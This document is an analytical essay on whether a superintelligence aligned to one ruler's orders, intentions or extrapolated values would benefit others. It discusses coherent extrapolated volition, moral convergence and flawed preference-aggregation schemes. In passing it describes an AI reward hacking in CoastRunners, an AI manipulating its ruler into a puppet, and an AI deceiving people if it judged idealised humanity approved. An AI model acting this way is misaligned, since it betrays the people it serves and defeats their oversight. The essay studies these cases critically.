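# Would an AI Aligned to a Single Ruler Do Good? Moral Convergence and the Values of One Person

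## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to. Gabriel and Ghazavi remarked in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that researchers had tended to align AI with the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. This does little harm while the AI is weak, but it matters a great deal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

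Suppose a prime minister gains sole control of the first superintelligence. Within a few years it has outclassed every army and every other AI, and it has cured ageing. She now has secure power, meaning power that no rival, revolt or death threatens. Some of her opinions about religion, neighbouring countries, animals and crime are mistaken. In this report, a ruler is the one person whose instructions or values a dominant AI serves, as she is here. This could happen without a coup. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a forum post, argues that people who run AI projects like power and would choose a machine that follows their own instructions over one that serves everybody's values.

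Whether the other eight billion people should despair depends on three questions, which are easy to run together.

For an AI to stably keep the prime minister's values, engineers would have to get them into the system, and the system would have to go on pursuing them as it learned, gained power and changed itself. Alignment that survives these changes is value-preserving alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning, the training method he concentrates on, teaches a system to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to build in, because they forbid certain acts even when those acts would do more good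 overall. If he is right, a ruler who believes in rights could end up with an AI that pursues a distorted version of her values.

The ruler's values may not be definite enough to keep. She wants to be merciful, and she also wants her enemies humiliated. *The self-unalignment problem* points out that alignment proposals usually neglect such conflicts within the person the AI is supposed to match. Her reflection may also be path-dependent, meaning that where it ends depends on the order in which she encounters arguments and experiences. In that case, "her values" refers to a range of possible endpoints, and somebody or something has to pick one.

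The third question is whether preserving the ruler's values would be good for everyone else. An AI that perfectly preserves a cruel person's definite values is about the worst case, so success on the two earlier questions doesn't show that the outcome would be good. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that AI should be aligned to human preferences at all, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

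### The optimistic argument

Some writers nonetheless expect a good outcome under almost any ruler. Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, and Habryka, in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, defended versions of this view in forum posts of 2026. Spelled out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People who do great harm act on false beliefs.
2. A capable AI corrects false beliefs.
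3. Well-meaning people with true beliefs and time to reflect converge on good values.
4. Most possible rulers are well-meaning.

So what the AI ends up doing hardly depends on who the ruler is.

Neither Habryka nor Herd would fully endorse the four premises. Habryka grants that humans may diverge radically as they reflect, and Herd relies heavily on the idea that safety improves a person's character. But a full defence of the conclusion would need roughly these four premises. "Well-meaning" here means having some goodwill towards others at the start, whatever one concludes later. Even an inquisitor who burns heretics to save souls may meet this standard. Moral convergence means that people (or AIs) with different starting values reach the same values through knowledge and reflection.

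Premises 2, 3 and 4 yield the conclusion without premise 1. The argument uses premise 1 to explain away the crimes of past tyrants. If the tyrants acted from error, their crimes are weak evidence that rulers lack goodwill. But if they knew the facts and wanted what they got, the crimes count against premise 4. Premises 1 and 4 are logically separate, but the same evidence bears on both.

Premise 2 can be false even if the other premises are true. The AI may know the truth, but the ruler may never ask for it. She may also order the AI to drop a subject, and an obedient AI will comply.

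Premise 3 claims both that reflection leads people to agree on values and that those values are good. Either claim could be false even if everyone were kind and fully informed. Two generous people might know all the facts and still rank liberty and safety differently, or everyone might agree on values that are wrong.

Premise 4 concerns who gains power. Most people could be well-meaning even if most of those who fight their way to the top are not. The word "most" also leaves out how much harm the rest could do. Herd himself gives the individuals most likely to gain control a 1 to 10 per cent chance of being truly horrible, and under one permanent ruler the outcome depends on that person rather than on the average candidate.

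The argument also implicitly assumes that the ruler reflects before she does anything irreversible. Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so that later reflection can no longer change them. If a prime minister has her AI permanently settle the constitution and the school curriculum in her first month, the argument does not apply to her, however wise she would have become by her second century.

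### Orders, intentions and reflected wishes

An instruction-following AI does what its principal (the person it answers to) tells it. Suppose the prime minister tells her AI to end crime in the capital. Taken literally, the order would permit emptying the city. The standard warning about literal instructions is the story of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Gabriel adds a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI trained to maximise its score circled to collect points and never finished the race.

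Intent alignment is meant to avoid this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. Such an AI can still misjudge what the ruler wants, but it would not empty the capital, since she plainly did not mean that. But if she did mean to jail the opposition and call it crime prevention, the AI would try to jail them. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that intentions can be as misinformed or unethical as instructions.

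Extrapolated values are what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. An AI that served the prime minister's extrapolated values might refuse her order to jail her opponents, because she would reject it herself under those conditions. The optimistic argument therefore works differently depending on what the AI follows. An AI that serves her extrapolated values does the reflecting for her before it acts. If it follows her orders or intentions instead, any convergence has to wait until she changes her own mind, and other people live under her rule in the meantime.

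How much new knowledge can change the ruler depends on what kind of wants she has. Terminal values are things a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental values are things she wants only as a means to something else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reserves the word "values" for criteria of choice that are not instrumental. If the ruler wants harsh prisons because she believes they reduce crime, good statistics may change her mind, but they are irrelevant if she wants criminals to suffer for its own sake. An instrumental want can also become terminal. A commenter on Habryka's post gave the example of a religious zealot who wants sinners in hell. By the time the zealot stops believing in God, hell may have become part of the zealot's picture of a just world, and the wish would survive. In that case, an AI that corrected the false belief would not remove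 the wish that came from it.

An old dispute about whether values can be false lies behind this. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks or wants, and anti-realists deny it. To a realist, cruelty may rest on a false belief that a superintelligence could in principle correct, while an anti-realist sees nothing of that kind to correct. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the worry that people can learn from events that a prediction is wrong, but not that a coherent set of values is wrong, so reflection may lead to many different values. Neither position settles premise 3, because a realist can think that people will see what is right and not care, and an anti-realist can expect human beings to converge because they share a psychology. Habryka says he is not arguing from moral realism.

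### Coherent extrapolated volition

Most of this discussion derives from a proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for Fred's wish for the diamond, as distinct from his decision to ask for box A.

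An AI would estimate a person's volition from a detailed model of their mind, by working out what they would decide if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up farther together with other people. Knowing more is enough to resolve the diamond example. Another example relies on the clause about the person one wishes to be. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The model shows that Fred's real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This result depends on Fred already disapproving of hatred. The clause would provide much less reason to exclude the murder if Fred were proud of his hatred, as some rulers have been of theirs.

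Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to be messy, and he named three ways it could go wrong. Spread is unpredictability. For example, Fred comes from islands where nobody has heard of AI, and properly educated versions of him from different possible futures would write different AIs. Muddle is self-contradiction. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as they are today.

The proposal is called "coherent" because it covers everyone alive. The AI acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes where many people's wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a confused, mild preference held by 60 per cent might lose to a clear, strong one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering the world towards something specific. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted these rules from the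 starting design to things humanity might choose for itself. He thought coherence was more likely than it looks, because many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact and because hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. This reasoning contains early forms of Premises 1 and 3. But he allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI should fail visibly and safely.

One reason to include everybody, and not just the wise or the programmers, is modesty, since programmers are ordinary people and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Another is peace, because if the builders' values decide the future, everyone has a motive to fight over who builds. Yudkowsky says that if al-Qaeda programmers were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, he would tell them not to trust their present selves and to include the whole world. He thinks he has to take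 the same advice. A collective procedure can also be reversed, because it can decide to give each individual control over their own affairs, whereas an individual procedure has no way to rewrite the rules for everyone.

Yudkowsky did not claim that a broad base guarantees decency. If only 20 per cent of people are nice, even after extrapolation, the rest might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them, which he called a real possibility. As a rough comparison, if the majority's character decides the collective result, pooling people's values gives a decent outcome when four in five are decent, while a ruler drawn at random is bad one time in five. When only one in five is decent, pooling gives a bad outcome, but a random ruler still has a one-in-five chance of being decent. Concentrating power in one person therefore makes the outcome depend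 on which person gets it, and actual rulers are not chosen at random.

Some writers, such as Habryka, now also speak of one person's CEV. Basing CEV on one person removes most of what the word "coherent" was meant to secure, because nobody else's objection can block anything and other people count only as far as the ruler, on reflection, would care about them. Two recent papers criticise even the original version. *Position* (2026) objects that its standard of correctness is still only what humanity would want, so an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approves of some benevolent deception. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

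### How much agreement is enough

"Convergence" can mean at least three things. In the strongest sense, reflective people end up with identical values, so the AI would build the same world for the prime minister as for the rival she defeated. Those values must favor the same outcomes, because two perfect egoists have values of the same form but want opposite things, since each wants what is best for himself. In a weaker sense, people's values need only be close enough for each to accept the other's world as good, even if neither would have chosen it first. In the weakest sense, nobody is massacred, enslaved or tortured, whoever rules, but the world could still be stunted, servile or nearly empty.

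Carlsmith explains why small moral differences might matter more than they do now. Moral outlooks that agree about charity and theft can lead to very different outcomes when something very powerful pushes each of them to its limit. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness over suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They can cooperate happily in ordinary politics, but if each had a superintelligence, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it with nobody in it. Carlsmith calls strong convergence among humans a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also thinks that a great many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that cared only about making paperclips, and the weakest reading may be nearly enough to support that claim.

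The claim that it hardly matters who rules, taken literally, requires identical values. People who only want to live well under a stranger's AI need only mutual acceptance. Habryka's main comparison is with a future that contains nothing of human value, and for that comparison avoiding atrocity is most of what is needed. Evidence for the weakest reading does not establish the stronger ones. A finding that nearly everyone, on reflection, condemns torture would be little evidence that the prime minister and her rival would want the same cities, the same families or the same number of people.

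## What an AI does when it serves one person

If engineers build an aligned AI to act on the extrapolated values of all humanity, it doesn't matter who switches it on, because that person's own values get no special weight. In a discussion of the forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant called the remark that "it shouldn't matter who does the job" "literally false", and another defended it by pointing to this kind of design, known as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

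The prime minister's AI, by contrast, serves her and gives other people only as much weight as she does. Whether it would act the same way for the rival she defeated depends on whether it follows the wording of her orders, what she means by them, or what she would want on reflection.

### The order to terraform Mars

Rogero's *A conversation on concentration of power* (April 2026), a dialogue he put together from real conversations, goes through these possibilities. Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He picked Elon Musk more or less at random as the ruler, and has him order the AI to terraform Mars (make it habitable).

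The job needs an enormous amount of material, and Earth is a nearby source, so an AI that went only by the wording would take the planet apart. Musk could add that the AI must leave enough for people to live comfortably, but then it would have to decide how much is enough. However many caveats he adds, the AI still has to use its judgement about whatever they leave out.

Suppose the AI tries to do what Musk meant. It has to decide whether it may cut down all of California's redwoods, or half of them, to make room for solar panels and factories. It also has to decide whether to wait for permits and what to do if the army tries to stop it. There would be so many trade-offs that asking Musk about each one would make the project very slow. So the AI has to predict his answers, including how he would react to things he would never have thought to forbid but would hate once he saw them.

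Even a very good model of the ruler wouldn't settle what the AI should do, because people are inconsistent. He might spare the redwoods or sacrifice them depending on how the AI raised the subject. He has also changed over the years, and the AI has to decide whether to serve him as he is now or as he was when he thinks he was at his best.

Then he gets drunk and orders the AI to reach Mars as fast as possible, whatever happens to the redwoods. If the AI obeys, it destroys something he cares about, and it knows he will hate himself in the morning. He might have insisted beforehand that it obey him in any state, because he finds anything else paternalistic, but Rogero thinks this makes things worse. An AI that does whatever he says and doesn't care what becomes of him has a reason to turn him into someone who asks for easy things.

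The AI can't avoid the problem by leaving the ruler's mind alone, either, because talking to a superintelligence changes what a person thinks, even if it only asks what he wants. Some of these changes would leave him healthier and grateful, and others would make him more suggestible. If the AI doesn't care which, Rogero expects it to end up controlling him like a puppet. If it does care, it has to have some idea of the person he wants to become, and Rogero says it is then carrying out CEV for a single person.

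That would serve the ruler well, but Rogero doesn't claim it would be good for anyone else. If the ruler's idea of his best self is mean and narcissistic, the AI will build a world that a mean narcissist would enjoy.

### Whether good service requires CEV

Rogero also makes the stronger claim that there is very little middle ground between single-person CEV and disaster. He allows that an AI could indulge a ruler's petty whims without ruining him, but thinks it would be very hard to build one on purpose. He expects that in the vast majority of attempts, the ruler would cease to exist as a real person and everyone would die.

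If an AI can serve someone safely only by acting on extrapolated values, then any ruler who survives to enjoy absolute power has an AI that does so. This would strengthen the optimistic argument considerably, because no tyrant whose AI simply follows orders would last long.

But the examples don't support so strong a claim. To handle the drunken order, the AI only needs to predict what the ruler will think the next morning, not what he would think after a thousand years of moral philosophy. A secretary who holds back an angry letter overnight is making the same sort of prediction. An AI could refuse to do anything its ruler would regret within the week without predicting what his ideal self would want. It would protect him from most of his blunders but do very little for his subjects, because a prime minister who wants to jail the opposition usually still wants to the next day.

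The Mars order is also unusually large and open-ended. Much of what rulers have wanted is narrower, such as reading everyone's letters or putting down a revolt in one province, and a crude reading of those orders would serve the ruler well enough. Rogero's complaint that asking questions takes too long applies mainly to someone in a race. A ruler whose power is secure and who doesn't expect to age has time to spend a decade answering questions about redwoods.

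Even the literature on CEV assumes that a powerful AI can be useful before anyone has worked out how to extrapolate a person's volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, calls CEV far too difficult for anybody's first attempt at a superhuman AI and recommends starting with a "Task AGI", a limited system that carries out some fairly simple but decisive job. CEV might come second, and would probably have to run on top of an AI that already does what people know they mean. A Task AGI does only one job, though, which is much less than governing on someone's behalf for centuries.

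An AI may still be able to serve someone whose wishes are inconsistent. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which one the person picks, or work out which they would enjoy most. It could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, and use one of the other methods if the answer depended too much on how this was explained. Or it could let them choose their own topping and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned. This last method requires almost no understanding of the person. An AI could serve a ruler with inconsistent wishes the same way, carrying out each choice as he makes it and avoiding anything that would obviously be catastrophic for him.

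Rogero's point about steering is harder to answer. An AI that talks to the prime minister every day for two hundred years will change her whether or not anyone wants it to, and an AI with only a crude idea of her wishes can't tell which changes she would welcome and which she would hate. He may be right that only extrapolation would keep her recognisably herself for that long. But a few years of crude, competent obedience would be enough for lock-in, so her subjects could be in trouble much sooner.

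### When two rulers get the same choice

Suppose that the AI can rank the available options by the values of whichever ruler it serves, and that it picks the one at the top. Write *u*<sub>r</sub>(*a*) for the score that option *a* gets by the values of ruler *r*. The AI's choice is independent of the ruler only if there is some option *a*\* such that

*u*<sub>r</sub>(*a*\*) ≥ *u*<sub>r</sub>(*a*) for every available option *a* and every candidate ruler *r*.

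In words, one option has to come first, or tie for first, under every candidate's values. Take two rulers, A and B, and two decisions:

| Decision | Option | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | End it | 10 | 10 |
| Famine | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Election | Hold it | 8 | −5 |
| Election | Cancel it | 0 | 6 |

The AI ends the famine whether it serves A or B, but it holds the election if it serves A and cancels it if it serves B. In both cases it is equally well aligned with the person it serves.

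A and B can meet this condition without having identical values, because they need only share a first choice and may rank the other options differently. They may also have different reasons for that choice. A could end the famine out of pity and B because hungry people riot. The hungry get fed either way, though B might stop feeding them after finding an easier way to prevent riots.

In another respect, the claim that a superintelligence's choices don't depend on the ruler is very demanding, because it covers all the thousands of matters the AI settles in running a country. If A and B had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing on each of a thousand independent yes-or-no questions, they would agree on all of them only about 37 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements might be trivial, such as what colour stamps should be, but a single one about who may have children would matter a great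 deal.

The participant who defended "it shouldn't matter who does the job" answered worries like this by arguing that people's selfish wishes mostly concern their own lives, and the universe is so large that people who want different things can usually each have them. In the example, this adds a third option, in which half the provinces hold elections and half don't. Suppose A scores it at 7 and B at 5. Both would probably be glad to settle for it if they had to bargain, but neither has to. A's AI still holds elections everywhere, because 8 is more than 7, and B's AI still cancels them everywhere, because 6 is more than 5.

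The split would tie for first place under A's values only if A didn't care at all how the other provinces live. So abundance ends quarrels over who gets how much, but it does much less about wishes for how other people should live, which are the wishes that make a ruler dangerous to strangers.

All of this assumes that the AI ranks options by the ruler's values, but an instruction-following AI acts on orders. If A orders an election and B forbids one, the AI does opposite things for them, even if B would have come to favor elections after a century of reflection. An intent-aligned AI would do the same, since B does intend to prevent the election. Even two rulers with the same values will give opposite orders if only one of them believes that a foreign government has bribed the opposition.

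For the AI to make the same choices whoever directs it, it must act on its rulers' extrapolated values, and those values must agree at least about which option is best. If the extrapolated values differ, extrapolation only represents the rulers' differences more accurately. An AI could also make the same choices by ignoring its rulers, but then it wouldn't be aligned to them.

Arbital has an analogy for CEV that does not get around this. Two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron, and each would hate to see the other's number built into an AI, but they can agree to build an AI that weighs evidence properly and let it find the answer. CEV is meant to work the same way for people who disagree about what is good. The scientists, however, are asking about the same electron, while A and B are asking about two different people when each asks "What would I want on reflection?" The analogy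 suits CEV for everyone better, since A and B can then agree on one question about all of humanity. Even then, Arbital considers it unlikely that every human being "embodies the same implicit moral questions", and so allows that people's extrapolated wishes may conflict.

### One person or everyone

Rogero would much rather an AI carry out the CEV of all humanity than that of one ruler, but he doesn't think every single-person CEV would be terrible. A few people would be horrified to find that an AI had put them in charge and would tell it to count everyone equally, so their personal CEV would become the collective one. Rogero says nobody should rely on getting such a ruler, but he has some hope for the average person too, because most people care about their family and friends, who care about their own family and friends, and so on.

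Concern weakens quickly along this chain. If each person gives a friend's concerns half the weight of their own, someone six friendships away from the ruler counts for one sixty-fourth through the chain. In a universe with plenty to spare, that may be enough to keep a stranger fed and housed, but it won't outweigh anything the ruler feels strongly about. The chain can also pass on grudges, if caring about friends includes caring about who has wronged them. Rogero thinks the future would be lost under a moral monster. He thinks the average person's CEV would probably be better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, but would still involve a great deal of horror and distortion as the world came to fit one person's ideals.

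The forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* mentions the argument that a lone dictator might be very idiosyncratic, or might never reflect on morality, and that most of the future's value would then be lost. The post lists this under "galaxy-brained arguments", but the argument doesn't need exotic premises, because when one person is in charge, nobody else's views can make up for that person's blind spots.

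Including more people doesn't always make things safer, because somebody has to decide how to combine what they want. In the election example, adding A's and B's scores gives 8 − 5 = 3 for holding the election and 0 + 6 = 6 for cancelling it, so a joint AI for A and B would cancel it. Halving all of B's scores doesn't change B's ranking, and the size of the numbers was arbitrary to begin with. But holding the election now gets 5.5 and cancelling it gets 3, so the AI would hold it.

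Thomas Cederborg, who has written a series of forum posts on what goals a powerful AI should have, argues that a single person already wants things, however confusedly, while humanity as a whole wants something only once somebody has chosen a rule for settling disagreements. People also disagree about which rule to choose.

Cederborg's best-known criticism concerns a version of CEV in which delegates represent people and negotiate for their extrapolated wishes. This version borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", which he designed for a person who can't decide between several moral theories. In Bostrom's model, delegates for each theory bargain and vote in an imaginary parliament. They have to bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that even a small party has some chance of getting everything it wants and a bare majority can't ignore the rest.

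Arbital says a parliament of this sort would be good for minorities. Vegans, for example, wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that cared intensely could win by concentrating its influence on the issue.

But people can also care intensely about hurting others. Suppose that 1 per cent of humanity sincerely wants everyone else to be in Hell. Suppose also that everyone else values Heaven at 1, an empty universe at 0 and Hell at −100. If the talks fail, the lottery makes a random person dictator, and an ordinary person can expect

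0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An empty universe is slightly better than that, so the ordinary delegates would rather give the fanatics the whole future, provided the fanatics agree not to torture anyone, than risk the lottery. The proportions come from a 2023 note in the Arbital entry, in which Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's argument.

The fanatics' bargaining position improves as their wishes get worse. If their Hell rated only −10, an ordinary person could expect 0.89 from the lottery and would have little reason to give anything up. If it rated −10,000, the lottery would be worth −99.01, and ordinary delegates would vote for a guaranteed lesser torment rated −99. This works only for people who really want the cruelty, because the delegates know what everyone wants, and someone bluffing would have no reason to carry out the threat after winning the lottery.

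Cederborg illustrates the effect with two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff thinks he does too, but he assumes that everyone would agree with him if they were better informed. When it turns out that many people would still eat meat after learning and considering all the facts, Jeff wants them punished. Before that, nobody could have told the two men apart by debating them. In the parliament, Jeff has far more bargaining power than Todd, so a few Jeffs would do most of the negotiating for a movement made up almost entirely of Todds.

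One objection is that people's preferences have a floor. Past a certain point, a person judges more torment to be hardly any worse, so threatening it has little further effect. Cederborg replies that an AI set on being as cruel as possible would come up with things far worse than its victims could imagine. A floor would limit how bad the final deal could get, but it wouldn't prevent the bad outcome in the original example, where Hell needs to be only about a hundred times as bad as Heaven is good.

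If the delegates in this parliament can't agree, a randomly chosen person rules alone. They make concessions to avoid that, so by their own reckoning the deal is no worse than a random dictator. But a random dictator brings a 99 per cent chance of something good and a 1 per cent chance of Hell, while the deal may guarantee a future that hardly anyone wanted. Under this bargaining rule, pooling may be unsafe even if ninety-nine people in a hundred are decent.

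Yudkowsky said the problem was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot it, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The parliamentary version had been public for years by then. The flaw was easy to miss because the model does little harm when applied to moral theories, as it originally was. Satisfying one moral theory hardly ever involves making another suffer, but among eight billion people, some will want others to suffer.

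Other ways of combining people's wishes also have weak points. Voting theorists often favour rules that choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. Cederborg imagines a 51 per cent majority who agree about everything and mildly prefer that the other 49 per cent suffer. Under such a rule, they would get their wish. In ordinary politics they would drop the idea because persecuting half the country risks civil war, but a superintelligence could do it for them at no risk.

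Another method rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread, and then adds them up. In Cederborg's counterexample, Bob likes exactly one option and rates all the others equally low. Because his scores hardly vary, the method stretches them. With *N* options, his favourite ends up about √*N* above the rest. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap between good and bad is 2. If eight billion such people all opposed Bob, their combined gap would be at most 16 billion, so his preference would outweigh theirs once *N* was greater than about 3 × 10²⁰. An AI choosing among all possible designs for its successor would have far more options than that.

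Cederborg thinks these failures all occur because the AI takes on preferences about a person, whom he calls Steve, without giving Steve a real say in which ones. He suggests that a preference about Steve should count only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat, because the AI would disregard their wish to see Steve in Hell. The rule still depends on what counts as concern, since the well-meaning inquisitor would say that he is thinking only of the heretics' well-being. Cederborg presents the rule as necessary for safety but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

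He goes further and argues that without such a rule, any AI that does what a group wants would be extremely bad for individuals. His examples show only that particular rules fail, and some of the damage comes from features a designer could change. If failed talks led to an idle AI instead of a randomly chosen dictator, nobody would have reason to accept a deal that was worse for them than an idle AI, however cruel the fanatics were. A stubborn minority might still block many good projects.

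The criticism doesn't favour a single ruler either. Under the prime minister's personal CEV, everyone except her is in Steve's position. She may wish them well, but they have no influence over whether she does. Cederborg considers it obvious that an AI serving one person can be terrible for others, and he writes about groups because the danger is harder to see there.

Having more people in power could also bring more conflict, even if none of them are fanatics. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* weighs this against the benefits of having many value systems among powerholders. Different outlooks allow moral trade, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it, and they plausibly improve reflection, but they also make coordination harder. The essay estimates that the ideal number of powerholders for reaching a near-best future is roughly ten thousand to a million, if they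 differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen living people do. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, including its unfairness.

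## Whether people do wrong because they believe false things

An AI that serves one person does what that person's values favour, so it matters whether harmful rulers have bad values or only false beliefs. According to premise 1 of the optimistic argument, people do great harm because they act on false beliefs. Socrates held a stronger version of this claim, that nobody does wrong willingly and all wrongdoing comes from ignorance, and philosophers have argued about it for more than two thousand years.

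### Why Socrates thought so

He gives his longer argument in Plato's *Protagoras* (Lamb's translation, 1924). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people say that a man can know which act is best and still do something else, because pleasure overcomes him.
2. But when they call a pleasure bad, they mean only that it brings pain later, such as illness or poverty, or costs them other pleasures. They call surgery and hard training good for the opposite reason. So by "good" they mean pleasant on the whole, and by "bad" they mean painful on the whole.
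3. If pleasure and the good are the same thing, either word can replace the other. The popular explanation then becomes that a man does what he knows is bad because the good overcomes him.
4. This is ridiculous, unless it means that he accepts a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good.
5. Anyone who makes that exchange has misjudged the sizes. Nearby pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and skill in measuring would correct the error.
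6. So what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance, and nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is bad.

Suppose a feast tonight would bring 5 units of pleasure, and the illness it causes tomorrow would bring 8 units of pain. Because the illness is a day away, it seems like only 3 units, so the feast seems worth it. Someone who measured both correctly would see a net loss of 3 and skip the feast.

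But the first four steps allow for a person who measures perfectly, sees the loss and eats anyway. Socrates rules this person out by assuming that everyone pursues whatever they think is better, and he says that doing otherwise is not in human nature. This assumption is the argument's psychological premise, and most later critics attack it.

Scholars also disagree about step 2. Shaw (2015) argues that the dialogue as a whole reflects Plato's opposition to hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. Wilburn (2016) attributes the hedonism to ordinary people and to Protagoras, the teacher Socrates is debating. If they are right, Socrates has mainly shown that people who measure everything by pleasure can't also blame pleasure for their mistakes.

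Socrates' argument in Plato's *Meno* doesn't assume hedonism. Meno claims that some people desire things they know are bad. Socrates asks whether these people expect the bad things to benefit them. If so, they don't really know that the things are bad, and they want something good but have misidentified it. If they know that the things will harm them, they also know that the harm will make them miserable. Nobody wants to be miserable, so Socrates concludes that nobody knowingly desires bad things.

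As Wolfsdorf (2006) points out in *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6*, "bad" here means harmful to oneself. This makes the argument much less useful against a tyrant, who mostly harms other people. Socrates needs the further premise that wronging others harms the wrongdoer to conclude that nobody knowingly wrongs others. Shaw lists the belief that injustice can be prudent among the popular mistakes the dialogue exposes. An ordinary tyrant has to worry about poison and revolt, and he can't tell his friends from his flatterers. A ruler with secure power has much less to fear. Socrates could still say that injustice itself harms such a ruler, whatever he gains by it, but that is very close to a moral claim, and the ruler may not believe it.

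Some scholars think Socrates meant something closer to extrapolated values. On Terry Penner's reading, which Wolfsdorf rejects for this passage, everyone desires what is really good for them, even when they are wrong about what that is. Suppose marrying an heiress would make John happy, and he wrongly believes Mary is an heiress. Most people would say John wants to marry Mary, but Penner's Socrates would say he doesn't, much as Yudkowsky would say Fred's volition is for the diamond, not the empty box. In another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, Socrates similarly argues that tyrants have no power, because they do what they think best without doing what they want. An AI that accepted this theory might refuse a tyrant's orders for the sake of the tyrant's own happiness, but it would protect his subjects only if hurting them made him unhappy.

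### Knowing better and doing worse

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". People often decide that they should stop drinking and then pour another glass. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

Aristotle concedes a good deal to Socrates in his own explanation. He says a person can have knowledge without being able to use it, like someone who is asleep or drunk. A man may know that rich food is bad for him, but while he is hungry he doesn't take in that the dish in front of him is rich food. He can still recite the rule, as a drunk can recite poetry, and he later regains the use of his knowledge, as a drunk does when he sobers up. So the weak-willed man does lack something at the time, but telling him the facts wouldn't help, because he could already state them himself.

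*Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum, 2013) describes another defence of the link between judgement and action, from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson distinguishes what a person judges best in light of all the relevant considerations from the unqualified judgement they act on. The drinker thinks that, all things considered, he should stop, but he also thinks, without qualification, that another glass would be better. This is irrational but possible, and he still does what he judges to be better in one sense.

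Weak-willed rulers don't lack the facts, but the optimist can still be fairly hopeful about them, because an AI can hold back an order until the ruler's temper has cooled. But a fit of temper explains an execution much better than it explains a network of prison camps that took ten years to build.

Aristotle also separates ignorance of particular facts from ignorance of principles. Suppose a man gives his sick friend medicine without knowing it is poison. If he is sorry afterwards, Aristotle thinks he deserves pity and pardon. Another man believes there is nothing wrong with poisoning a friend for his money. He is ignorant of what he ought to do, and Aristotle thinks this sort of ignorance makes him wicked and doesn't excuse him. So Aristotle agrees that bad people are ignorant, but he has much less faith in curing them by argument, because he thinks people get their first principles in ethics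 largely from upbringing and habit.

### Wanting what is bad

The drinker wants the wine and puts up with the consequences. In his *Confessions*, Augustine describes something that seemed worse to him. When he was about sixteen, he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree at night. The pears weren't especially good, and the boys threw most of them to the pigs. "It was foul, and I loved it," he writes. The boys enjoyed the theft because it was forbidden.

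*The Theft of the Pears* (2016) explains why this troubled him. Augustine believed that everything that exists is good, so something good about the theft should have attracted him, but he couldn't find anything that seemed sufficient. He wondered whether he had enjoyed breaking a law with impunity, as a poor imitation of God's omnipotence, and he was sure he wouldn't have stolen the pears alone. Both suggestions somewhat support Socrates's view, since a boy who wants to feel powerful or to belong to a gang wants something that seems good to him. But neither involves a false belief about the pears, their owner or the law.

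The "guise of the good" is modern philosophers' name for the view that everything a person desires or pursues seems good to them in some way. Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) is one of the best-known attacks on it. According to Tenenbaum, Stocker relies almost entirely on counterexamples, including perversity, depression and accidie (a listless loss of interest in what one knows to be worthwhile). Some people seem to want things because they are bad, and others can't bring themselves to want what they agree would be good. David Velleman, another critic, complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square". Kirwin's *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (2023) summarizes the critics' thought as being that people also act from malice, hatred, despair and apathy.

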